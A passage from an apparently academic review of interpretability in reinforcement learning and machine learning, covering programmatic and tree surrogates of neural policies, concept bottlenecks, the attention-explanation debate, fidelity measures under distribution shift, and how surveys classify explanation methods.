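The method tries programs that resemble the current one, shorter ones first, and tunes their constants. The best program then drives a lap. It will reach positions the network never reached, so the method computes what the network would have done there and adds those responses to the records. The cycle repeats until the reward stops rising. After that, the program drives the car without the network.

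One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the 29 sensors. On a scale from 0 to 1, its target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. The rest of the program is the PID formula with the constants 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79.

This program is intrinsic because a person restricted its form in advance and it drives the car itself. It is also post-hoc because the method derived it from a trained network. Verma and colleagues' tests of reduced versions suggest that PIRL needs both the network and the sketch. On the harder of their two tracks, when the search ran without the network or without the sketch, it found no program within its twelve-hour limit that could finish the race. On the easier track, a program found without the network did finish, but took 2:07 per lap, compared with 1:02 for the program found with the network.

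Descriptions of PIRL differ accordingly. Puiutta and Veith classify it as intrinsic but note that its policies mimic a network's. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes the search as imitation learning. Verma and colleagues say that imitation learning aims to match the expert, whereas PIRL uses the network only to guide a search for high reward. The label "intrinsic, extracted from a network" gives a reader more information than "intrinsic" or "post-hoc" alone.

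It matters a good deal that the program itself drives. For Mountain Car, Verma and colleagues print a short program in their appendix that pushes left if the position is below 0.2498 and the velocity is above 0.0035, and otherwise pushes right. Anyone who knows the task can see that this won't work, because it pushes against the car's motion most of the time. Reversing the velocity test gives a sensible rule, which pushes left until the car is rolling right at more than 0.0035 and then pushes right. The printed version is probably a misprint, and nobody could find a mistake like that by reading the weights of a neural network.

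Readable programs also allow proofs. Verma and colleagues proved automatically that if the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over a few steps, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The proof applies to the car's real behaviour only because the program controls the car.

### Replacing a network or describing it

Liu and colleagues' tree for Mountain Car, described earlier, instead imitates the Q-values of a network that still chooses the actions. If the tree favours a push to the left where the network favours a push to the right, the network pushes the car right and the tree's prediction is wrong. If the tree chose the actions, it would push the car left, even though the tree and the method that produced it would be the same.

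Classifiers offer the same choice. In distillation, a bank trains a network $\hat f$ on its loan records and then trains a small tree $g$ to reproduce the network's scores:

$$\min_{g} \sum_{i} \big(g(x_i) - \hat f(x_i)\big)^2.$$

The bank trains the tree on the network's scores instead of the yes-or-no labels in the records, and it can compute as many scores as it likes, including for made-up applicants. Inspecting the tree wouldn't show whether the bank uses it to make loan decisions or only to explain the network's decisions. If the tree makes the decisions, the path through it is the reason for a refusal. If the bank keeps the network and uses the tree to write letters to applicants, the path is a guess about the reason, and its value depends on how well the tree matches the network.

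The model being imitated needn't be a trained one, either. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) extracts one program for swinging a pendulum upright from a neural policy and another from a handwritten policy. Both programs were simple and performed almost as well as the originals. If being derived from a trained model settled the label, only the first program would be post-hoc, even though both are readable and can control the pendulum. When the criteria conflict, it therefore makes sense to base the label on which object makes the decisions, and to report separately how that object was obtained.

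### Named concepts inside a network

Some models are interpretable only at an intermediate step. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) divides an image classifier into two parts. One part, $g$, predicts a list of concepts chosen by people, and the other, $f$, predicts the label from that list alone, so the output for an image $x$ is $f(g(x))$. A model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays first predicts ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can correct that entry, and $f$ then recomputes the grade.

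Koh and colleagues compared these models with standard networks on the x-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species, for which they used 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models had slightly smaller root mean square errors in the grade than the standard network (0.418 against 0.441). On the birds, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

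A post-hoc method was less accurate on the same concepts. A linear model, called a probe, predicted the bird concepts from the internal activity of an already trained standard network. It got 9.3% of them wrong, compared with 3.1% for the jointly trained bottleneck model. A network not trained on the concepts may not represent them in a form that a simple probe can extract.

The bottleneck model is still only partly intrinsic. A detected bone spur helps explain the grade, but the detection itself is unexplained because $g$ is a deep image network. For the birds, $f$ is a single linear layer whose weights people can inspect, but for the x-rays it is a small three-layer neural network, so even the step from concepts to grade is hard to follow by hand.

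How strongly the concepts constrain the model also varies. One version of the method trains both parts together by minimising

$$L_Y + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{C_j},$$

where $L_Y$ is the error on the label and $L_{C_j}$ the error on concept $j$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary network with no reason to match the concepts. With a very large $\lambda$, it amounts to training the concept part first and the rest afterwards. Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ for the x-rays and only 0.01 for the birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same two values and acknowledges that its results depend heavily on them. So "restricted before training" covers a continuous range of models, and the architecture diagram looks the same for all of them.

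Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species in the bird data the same concept labels, by majority vote, to remove noise. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that this introduces artifacts. A crow with its wings out of view still has the label "black wings". High concept accuracy on these photographs therefore can't rule out that a network identifies the species first and derives the wing colour from it, which is the reverse of the reasoning that the model's form suggests.

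### Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Du and colleagues count attention models as intrinsically interpretable. In the text classifiers discussed here, a network turns each word $t$ of a review into a vector $h_t$, assigns each vector a weight $\alpha_t$ so that the weights add up to 1, and predicts the label from the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. The weights are part of the calculation, so displaying them requires no second model. However, the words with the highest weights may not be the ones responsible for the prediction.

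Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that conclusion on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. If attention weights measure importance, they should rank words in roughly the same order as other measures, such as the gradient or the change in output from deleting a word. The average agreement with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

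Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged, and often found them. For one negative film review, the network put most of its attention weight on "waste". When they moved that weight to "was", the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction.

In the networks that Jain and Wallace mainly studied, each $h_t$ also carries information from the surrounding words, so a weight on the position of "waste" isn't a weight on that word alone. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose substantially, to between 0.48 and 0.84. Both kinds of network have attention weights, so having attention doesn't determine how readable a model is.

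Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the component that computes them. Finding alternative weights for one review at a time doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation needn't be the only possible one. They found that on some datasets attention contributed too little for the dispute to matter. For one set of news articles, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960.

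For a fairer test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to make nearly the same predictions as the originals with very different attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights generally couldn't move as far as when Jain and Wallace altered them separately for each text. To check whether the weights were useful outside the networks that had produced them, Wiegreffe and Pinter then fed them into a simple classifier that processes each word separately. They measured the classifier's F1 score on two sets of hospital notes (diabetes and anemia) and two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDb).

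| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple classifier's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on all four datasets, though only slightly on SST. The alternative weights did much worse on three of them. So ordinary training produces weights that reflect something about which words matter. But the look-alike networks also confirm part of Jain and Wallace's argument, since a model can make the same predictions with weights that highlight other words.

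Wiegreffe and Pinter trace the rest of the disagreement to two meanings of "explanation". A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, and a faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can have either property without the other. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and found that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Rankings based on gradients often predicted a weight's effect better than its size did.

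Researchers still use attention this way, and sometimes test the explanations it gives. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which laws apply to a legal case, treats attention over sentences as a partial explanation and removes the highest-weighted sentences to see whether the predictions change. This test is sensible because, although the weights come from inside the model that makes the prediction, the claim that a highlighted word caused the prediction needs as much testing as a saliency map does.

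### How large a readable model can be

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could work through it in reasonable time. By this criterion, intrinsic interpretability is a matter of degree. Lipton adds that a decision tree's simulatability depends on whether one counts the whole tree or only the steps needed for one prediction.

A decision tree for loans with 7 nodes has three questions and four outcomes. An applicant answers two of the questions, and a loan officer could memorise the whole tree. A tree of about 7,000 nodes has about 3,500 questions, but each applicant answers only about 12 of them if the tree is well balanced. The officer could still check one refusal in a minute or two, but would have to read all 3,500 questions to understand the bank's lending policy. The large tree is therefore readable for local explanations but practically opaque for global ones, so a timing label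 (intrinsic or post-hoc) may be correct for only one of these scopes.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about rules: each may be simple, but with enough of them nobody can work out the decision in their head. Researchers deal with this by limiting how complex a model can be. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which says inherently interpretable models vary widely, caps the depth of its decision trees. In the racing experiments, Verma and colleagues allowed at most five nested if-statements, and if two programs had lap times within a second of each other, they kept the one with fewer. These limits are reasonable, but they are the researchers' judgements about what people can follow. Verma and colleagues say interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment, and they don't test whether anyone understands their programs.

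### Whether readable models help people

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran such tests in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its coefficients or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

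In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best ($p < 0.001$). But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box ($p = 0.5$), although on ordinary apartments following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. People who saw all eight coefficients made larger errors in guessing the model's predictions than the other groups did.

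The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that people who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't ($p = 0.003$). A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they saw any model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd apartment. To test this, they showed half of 800 new participants a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The groups that saw coefficients again did worse without the warning ($p < 0.001$), but there was no significant difference with it.

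Readable models can still help people find flaws. The researchers used the coefficients to design the trap, because they could see that the model overvalued bathrooms. But they were looking for a flaw and had time to think, while participants were pricing one apartment after another. The study covers only laypeople and one linear model. It compares readable models with unexplained black boxes, so it provides no evidence on whether post-hoc explanations would have done better. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that people will catch more errors just because a model is intrinsic.

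### The case for readable models in high-stakes decisions

According to Wiegreffe and Pinter, Cynthia Rudin's 2018 paper *Please stop explaining black box models for high stakes decisions* distinguishes explanation from interpretability. Rudin takes an explanation to be a plausible reconstruction of how a model decided, which may not be faithful. Interpretability requires people to understand the overall relationship between inputs and outputs, as they can from the coefficients of a linear regression. Rudin considers interpretability harder to achieve but more desirable.

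If a bank uses a neural network to decide on applications and a decision tree to explain its decisions, a refused applicant may spend months paying off a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal. Using the tree to make the decisions as well would at least give the applicant the real reason.

Evidence is mixed for the common objection that readable models predict less well. PIRL's program was about 13% slower than the network on one track and 45% slower on the other, while the concept bottleneck model did slightly worse than a standard model on the bird task and slightly better on the knee task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite several studies in which simple models were as accurate as complex ones. Any loss in accuracy has to be measured for each task, so a bank can't know how much it would lose until it tries a readable model.

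Other objections concern the benefits. Trees and linear models can grow too large to read, so choosing one doesn't guarantee a readable model. The apartment experiments suggest that even a small, fully visible model may not help people notice errors. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that plausible explanations have legitimate uses, and mention studies in which post-hoc explanations increased people's trust. For high-stakes decisions, though, that finding supports Rudin's concern, because an explanation can raise trust whether or not it is correct.

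Rudin's argument is strongest when somebody has to audit or contest a decision, because an auditor has time to look for flaws and needs to examine the model that made the decision. It is weaker as a reason to expect that everyday users will make better decisions. The argument applies to whichever model makes the decisions, however that model was obtained. A tree distilled from a network therefore satisfies it as well as a tree trained on the original records, provided that the bank then stops using the network.

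*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, by Glanois and colleagues, separates "interpretability" from "explainability". This distinction suits PIRL better than a choice between intrinsic and post-hoc, because a program can be interpretable in itself and also be the product of a post-hoc operation on a network. But usage remains unsettled. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) contrasts Lipton, for whom explanation is post-hoc interpretability, with Miller, who treats explainability and interpretability as the same thing. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), still lists the difference between the two words among the field's open questions, along with how to measure a policy's interpretability without user studies.

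### What reinforcement learning changes

All these ambiguities also occur in supervised learning, so the timing label keeps its meaning in RL. Verma and colleagues note that one could define frameworks like PIRL for other kinds of learning. But conflicts between the grounds for the label are probably more common in RL, because readable policies are hard to learn directly. A bank can train a decision tree on its records, each of which includes the right answer. In Mountain Car, it is hard to tell from a return of −120 at the end of a run which line of a program to change. A trained network provides a target action for every state, which makes finding a readable policy close to supervised learning. Puiutta and Veith found that most of the XRL methods they surveyed imitate and simplify a complex model instead of building a simple one from the start.

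Replacing the original model also has larger consequences for an agent, because an agent's actions affect its later inputs. A bank that switches from a network to a distilled tree will at first see much the same applicants. But a program that takes over a car from a network soon reaches positions the network would have avoided, and small errors there lead to positions even further from those the network would reach. When Verma and colleagues left out the step that records what the network would do in the positions the program reaches, their search found no program that could complete a lap on either track.

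## Checking a surrogate when the model chooses its own inputs

The usual measure of fidelity is a simple count. Give the surrogate and the original model the same inputs, and take the share on which their outputs match. For a surrogate policy $\hat\pi$ and an original policy $\pi^*$, over a set $S$ of states, that is

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi^*(s)\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026), which both explain agents that play Atari games, use this formula.

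Scoring a surrogate tree against the network it imitates works just as well for a bank's models, with applicants in place of states. For an agent, though, a high score on states from the network's runs doesn't show how the surrogate will behave in the states it reaches when it chooses the actions itself.

### One disagreement in a hundred

Suppose a surrogate for Mountain Car has a 1% chance at each step of choosing a different push than the network does, independently of the other steps. The chance of no disagreement in 100 steps is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so nearly two in three 100-step runs contain at least one disagreement.

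For the bank, 1% disagreement means one wrong prediction per hundred applicants, and the other 99 are unaffected. For the car, it depends on what happens next. If the car recovers immediately, the surrogate spoils one step per run on average. If a wrong push spoils that step and every later one, the average is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1 - 0.99^{t}\big) \approx 37$$

spoiled steps. Fidelity on the network's states is 99% in both cases. (Real disagreements aren't independent, since a tree that is wrong in one state is often wrong in the neighbouring ones too.)

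Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. It is about imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert. Here the expert $\pi^*$ is the original network and the learner $\hat\pi$ is the surrogate. A run lasts $T$ steps, and each action costs between 0 and 1. $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run under policy $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the surrogate disagrees with the expert in a state drawn from the expert's own runs. Then

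$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The chance of any disagreement during a run is at most $T\varepsilon$, and after the first one the surrogate can lose at most 1 on each of at most $T$ steps, so the expected extra loss is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. With $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this bound is 100, the most a run can lose, so 99% fidelity guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an extra loss of at most 1 would take 99.99% fidelity. The loss in Mountain Car is probably smaller than this worst case, but Ross and colleagues point out that in some problems it does grow with the square of $T$.

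### Collecting data where the surrogate goes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm that follows the same cycle as Verma and colleagues' racing method. It trains a policy on the expert's runs, then repeatedly runs the current policy, adds the expert's answers for the states it reaches, and retrains on all the data. After several rounds, it keeps the policy that does best in validation.

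The benefit comes from measuring $\varepsilon$ on the surrogate's own states instead of the expert's. The bound then becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can get back to normal within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only as $T\varepsilon$. But if a single mistake forfeits the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than before.

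DAgger's guarantee also requires the training loss to be bounded and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The $\varepsilon$ in the guarantee is the lowest average error that any policy of the allowed type achieves on the collected states, and the bound also includes an added constant. More rounds therefore won't help if no tree of the permitted size can copy the network.

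Decision trees, the most common readable surrogates, don't meet the convexity condition, as Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) acknowledge in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. DAgger is still a sensible procedure for trees, but the proof doesn't cover them. It also requires an environment in which to run the surrogate, so someone who has only a factory's logs can't use it.

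A model of the environment can fail in the same way as a model of the agent. *Koopman-based surrogate modeling for reinforcement-learning-control of Rayleigh-Benard convection* (2026) describes training policies to control the circulation in a heated fluid, using a learned model of the fluid. The policies learn to merge four circulating cells into two, a state that random actions hardly ever produce. A fluid model trained on random actions couldn't predict that state, so policies trained on that model stopped improving. A fluid model trained on data from the policies was less accurate for the initial four cells but more accurate later.

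### Good fit, bad driving

In *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018) built trees to imitate the Q-values of deep Q-networks in Mountain Car, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and the phone game Flappy Bird. These Linear Model U-Trees (LMUTs) have a linear model at each leaf. The Mountain Car trees are a good illustration because the researchers measured fidelity separately from how well the trees drove the car.

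They collected data in two ways. "Experience training" uses every state recorded while the network was learning, labelled with the finished network's Q-values. "Active play" uses new runs, with actions that are random at first and increasingly the trained network's own. Fidelity was the average error in the Q-values on held-out data. For play performance, each tree chose the actions itself for 100 games. These are the Mountain Car results, with standard tree-learning algorithms (CART and two versions of M5) for comparison:

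| Model | Average error in Q-values | Leaves | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | – | −126.43 |
| M5, linear models in the leaves | 0.183 | 240 | −178.72 |
| M5, constants in the leaves | 0.265 | 780 | −200.00 |
| CART | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157.19 |
| LMUT, experience training | 0.467 | 621 | −154.57 |
| LMUT, active play | 0.475 | 453 | −149.91 |

In Mountain Car, ranking the trees by return nearly reverses their ranking by error. M5 with constants had a little over half the LMUT's error, but its return was −200, which is what a car gets if it never reaches the flag within the usual limit of 200 steps. In Flappy Bird, the best-fitting tree (M5 with linear models) also played worse than the LMUT with experience training, scoring 78 to the LMUT's 98. The network scored 123. The LMUT had both the smallest error and the best play only in Cart Pole.

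Part of the reason is that an agent acts on the ranking of its Q-values. If the network assigns two pushes values of −29.4 and −29.6, errors of 0.15 in opposite directions are enough to reverse the choice, while a much larger error that shifts both values equally leaves it unchanged. Another reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that the early records come from a network that was still driving badly, and the standard algorithms fit those states as closely as the ones a competent driver meets. LMUTs learn from the data in sequence and fit the recent part more closely.

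In the influence scores for Mountain Car, velocity counts for more than twice as much as position. Liu and colleagues calculated each feature's score by taking how much each split on it reduces the spread of the Q-values, scaling that up by the feature's weight in the linear model, and adding up the results over the tree. The scores therefore measure influence on the predicted number of steps to the flag, and a feature could change that number a lot without ever changing which way the car pushes. The scores also describe a tree, and the best LMUT took about 23 steps longer than the network to reach the flag.

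### Weighting states by what a mistake would cost

Bastani and colleagues' method, VIPER, adds to DAgger a measure of how much each state matters. It gives a state $s$ the weight

$$w(s) = V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the return to expect if the network keeps choosing the actions, and the second term is the return after the worst possible action. If the three pushes are worth −29.4, −29.5 and −29.6, the weight is 0.2. If they are worth −20, −20.5 and −50, it is 30. VIPER then draws its training states in proportion to these weights, so the tree-growing algorithm sees the second state 150 times as often as the first.

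Bastani and colleagues use a corridor example to show why plain agreement can mislead. The corridor has a prize near the left end, which the agent can reach only by turning down at the correct point, and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but earns nearly as much as the best policy. The second policy is a far better controller, but it is useless as an explanation of the original agent because it goes in the opposite direction.

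On a version of the video game Pong with seven state variables, a 769-node tree from VIPER got the perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. On cart-pole, three nodes were enough for a perfect score. On the harder half-cheetah robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189.

In a simplified Pong where the paddle only has to keep the ball in play, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in sampled games. Bastani and colleagues then used an automatic solver to check all permitted starting positions. The solver found one near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network didn't fail there, so the tree differed from the network in a way the sampled games hadn't shown. The researchers fixed the tree by adding one node at the top.

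Large trees remain hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees aren't simulatable in Lipton's sense, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that they don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. The weighting is also a problem for anyone who wants explanations, because a tree that concentrates on critical states can be wrong in states where the choice barely matters, and somebody may well ask about one of those.

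### Recent extraction methods

Newer work uses both kinds of test, though not always together. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) trains a tree for each agent in a team on 100,000 state-action pairs from 1,000 episodes, and measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out pairs. The trees have about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. Held-out pairs are a good check against memorising the training data. But unless they include states from the trees' own runs, they don't show which states the team would reach with the trees in control, and one agent's mistake can change what its teammates see.

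Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, report that a shallow tree balanced a pendulum as well as the network it was distilled from. They generated the training data with "Noisy Oracle Rollouts". The name suggests that noise pushes the network off its usual path, which would give the tree examples of how to recover. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) cuts branches from a distilled tree step by step and compares each version's structure with its benchmark performance, which shows when the cuts start to affect performance.

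A surrogate can perform well without being faithful to the policy it explains. In the SILVER experiments, the surrogate tree outperformed the original policy, so the two must behave differently. The researchers then showed the tree and some states from Ms. Pac-Man to 30 people with RL training, and asked them which action the tree would choose. A correct answer shows that a person can read the tree, but it is evidence about the original agent only if the tree matches the agent in that state.

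### Inputs that shift in supervised learning

The problem also affects classifiers with fixed test sets, because LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining single predictions, generate their own inputs. LIME makes altered copies of an applicant's record, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. SHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing some features with background values. Many of the altered records describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old who has had the same job for 30 years.

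In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this weakness to hide discrimination. For a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, they built a classifier that decides by gender alone, then trained a detector to tell real records from altered copies. The combined model uses gender for real applicants and a harmless feature, loan payments as a share of income, for anything that looks altered. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for 91% of held-out applicants, and the attack on SHAP worked for 85%. In data on 6,172 criminal defendants, where the hidden feature was race, the figures were 100% and 84%.

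On held-out data about real people, the versions built to fool LIME always made the same decisions as the openly biased classifier, and those built to fool SHAP did so between 75% and 91% of the time. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. A bank would have to cheat deliberately to cause this failure, whereas a surrogate driver can leave the familiar states by accident. In both cases, somebody fits a surrogate on one set of inputs and relies on it for another.

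Ordinary changes in the population can lower an explanation's fidelity. In *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020) fitted explanations of a neural network on people from one place and tested them on people from another. They used data on defendants from two states, students from two school districts, and patients from two counties. For the defendants, fidelity fell from 0.79 to 0.64 with LIME and from 0.76 to 0.66 with SHAP, both adapted to give global explanations. Across the three datasets, the relative drops were between 12% and 19% for these two methods and between 21% and 23% for MUSE, a rule-based method.

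Their own method, ROPE, looks for the explanation $E$ that matches the black box $B$ best under the worst small shift $\delta$ of a few features:

$$\min_E\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\,B(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is a penalty for disagreement. Its fidelity fell by at most about 7%. A single ROPE model for everyone had lower fidelity to begin with (0.61 or 0.64 for the defendants), but versions with a separate model for each subgroup did as well as the competing methods or better.

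Lakkaraju and colleagues also give an example of an explanation with perfect fidelity but the wrong reason. Suppose two features always have the same value, the black box uses only the second, and the explanation uses only the first. The explanation matches the black box on every record until the two features differ. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) finds a similar problem in language models. On four classification benchmarks, models with similar predictions can differ sharply in which parts of the input caused those predictions.

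A shift in inputs can also reduce a surrogate's fidelity more in one direction than the other. *Faithful to What?* (2025) trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of incomes, and measured how well a linear surrogate matched it. The fidelity score held up for the richest tenth but fell to 0.289 for the poorest tenth.

### When a classifier changes its own data

Lipton's borrowers, who ask for larger credit lines to improve their debt ratio, are a case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it later receives. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data its own use produces:

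$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta,\ \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})\big).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is measured on the data it would itself produce. A performatively stable model has the lowest error on the data it produces, but it may not be optimal, because another model could produce data that is easier to predict.

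A surrogate's fidelity can fall even if neither model changes. Suppose a bank's network refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 0.40, and the surrogate tree puts the limit at 0.38. If 1% of applicants fall between the two limits, fidelity is 99%. Suppose people then learn the rule, and another 10% of applicants lower their ratio from above 0.40 to just under it. The models now disagree on 11% of applicants, and fidelity is 89%.

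The mathematics is also close to that of imitation learning. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, converges to performative stability. Ross and colleagues' guarantee for DAgger also relies on the no-regret property.

In the bank example, errors don't compound within a run, because applicants adapt over months and one person's refusal doesn't usually make the next person's file unfamiliar to the model. But some supervised models do have this problem, as in an example by Kääriäinen that Ross and colleagues cite. A model learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, and then has to work from its own predictions. Under their formula, a 1% error rate in training leads to about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence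 of 100, even though no reward or agent is involved. So compounding depends on whether a model's outputs become its next inputs, which is always possible in RL and also happens in some supervised tasks.

### Choosing a fidelity test

The right test depends on what people will use the surrogate for, and a surrogate for an RL agent doesn't always need the most demanding one. If the network keeps driving and the tree only describes its choices, fresh recordings of the network's runs are a fair sample of the states the tree needs to describe. Compounding errors become a problem when the tree takes over the driving, or when a reader follows the tree through several steps to predict where the car will go.

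| Use of the surrogate | Inputs for the test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Describes a classifier | New records, including groups or regions absent from the fitting data | Agreement, reported for each group |
| Explains one prediction from altered copies | Real records similar to the one in question, as well as the copies | Agreement on each set separately |
| Describes a classifier that people adapt to | Records from after deployment | Agreement, measured again at intervals |
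| Describes an agent that stays in control | Fresh states from the agent's runs | Agreement, both plain and weighted by the cost of a mistake |
| Predicts whole runs of an agent | Runs of both policies from the same starting states | Steps until the first disagreement, and how far the paths diverge |
| Replaces the agent | States from the surrogate's own runs | Return, plus a search for rare failures |

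Explanations that only highlight features or states need another kind of test, because they don't choose actions. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly remove whatever the explanation marks as critical and count a large drop in the agent's performance as high fidelity. The test has the same weakness as LIME, since an agent may do badly on a screen with missing pixels simply because it has never seen one.

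Someone who has only an agent's logs can measure how often the surrogate agrees with the agent on recorded states but can't test the surrogate's own runs. They can accurately report "98% fidelity on states from the agent's runs", but this doesn't establish that the surrogate behaves like the agent 98% of the time.

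## How surveys sort the same methods

If the labels are clear, two surveys should put the same method in the same category. Fourteen methods appear in both Puiutta and Veith's survey and Saulières's, but the two surveys agree fully on the scope of only six.

### The two surveys

Puiutta and Veith looked for papers from 2010 to 2020 and sorted their selection into four cells. Two entries are global and intrinsic, one is local and intrinsic, eight are global and post-hoc, and seven are local and post-hoc. Three methods appear as both global and local, so the 18 entries cover 15 distinct methods. (They mention thirteen in their discussion, which matches neither number.) Twelve of the 15 are post-hoc.

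The three methods listed twice are van der Waa and colleagues' simulated consequences and two kinds of surrogate tree, one of them Liu and colleagues' Linear Model U-Tree. Listing a tree twice makes sense because the whole tree is a global explanation and each path is a local one. The same reasoning applies to PIRL's racing program, but Puiutta and Veith list it only as global. They follow Adadi and Berrada, whose categories are rough and can overlap, and they give no rule for when a method belongs in two categories.

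Saulières's survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026. It covers more than 250 papers published up to 2024, many of them found through twelve earlier surveys. Saulières asks two questions about each method, "What?" and "How?" The first is about what the method explains, which can be the agent's policy, a sequence of its interactions with the environment, or a single action. The second is about how the method explains it. For example, a method might explain an action by the features of the state that mattered or by the outcomes the agent expects.

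Having "sequence" as a target means that an explanation of one run doesn't have to be classed as local or global. Few methods need this extra category, though. Saulières's totals add up to 176 entries for policies, 86 for actions and 13 for sequences, with some papers counted more than once.

Saulières places intrinsic and post-hoc methods under "How?" and splits readable policies into two groups. In the "inherently understandable" group, the agent learns a single readable policy. In the surrogate group, a second, readable policy imitates an opaque one.

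| Form of the readable policy | Inherently understandable | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of skills | 20 | – |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
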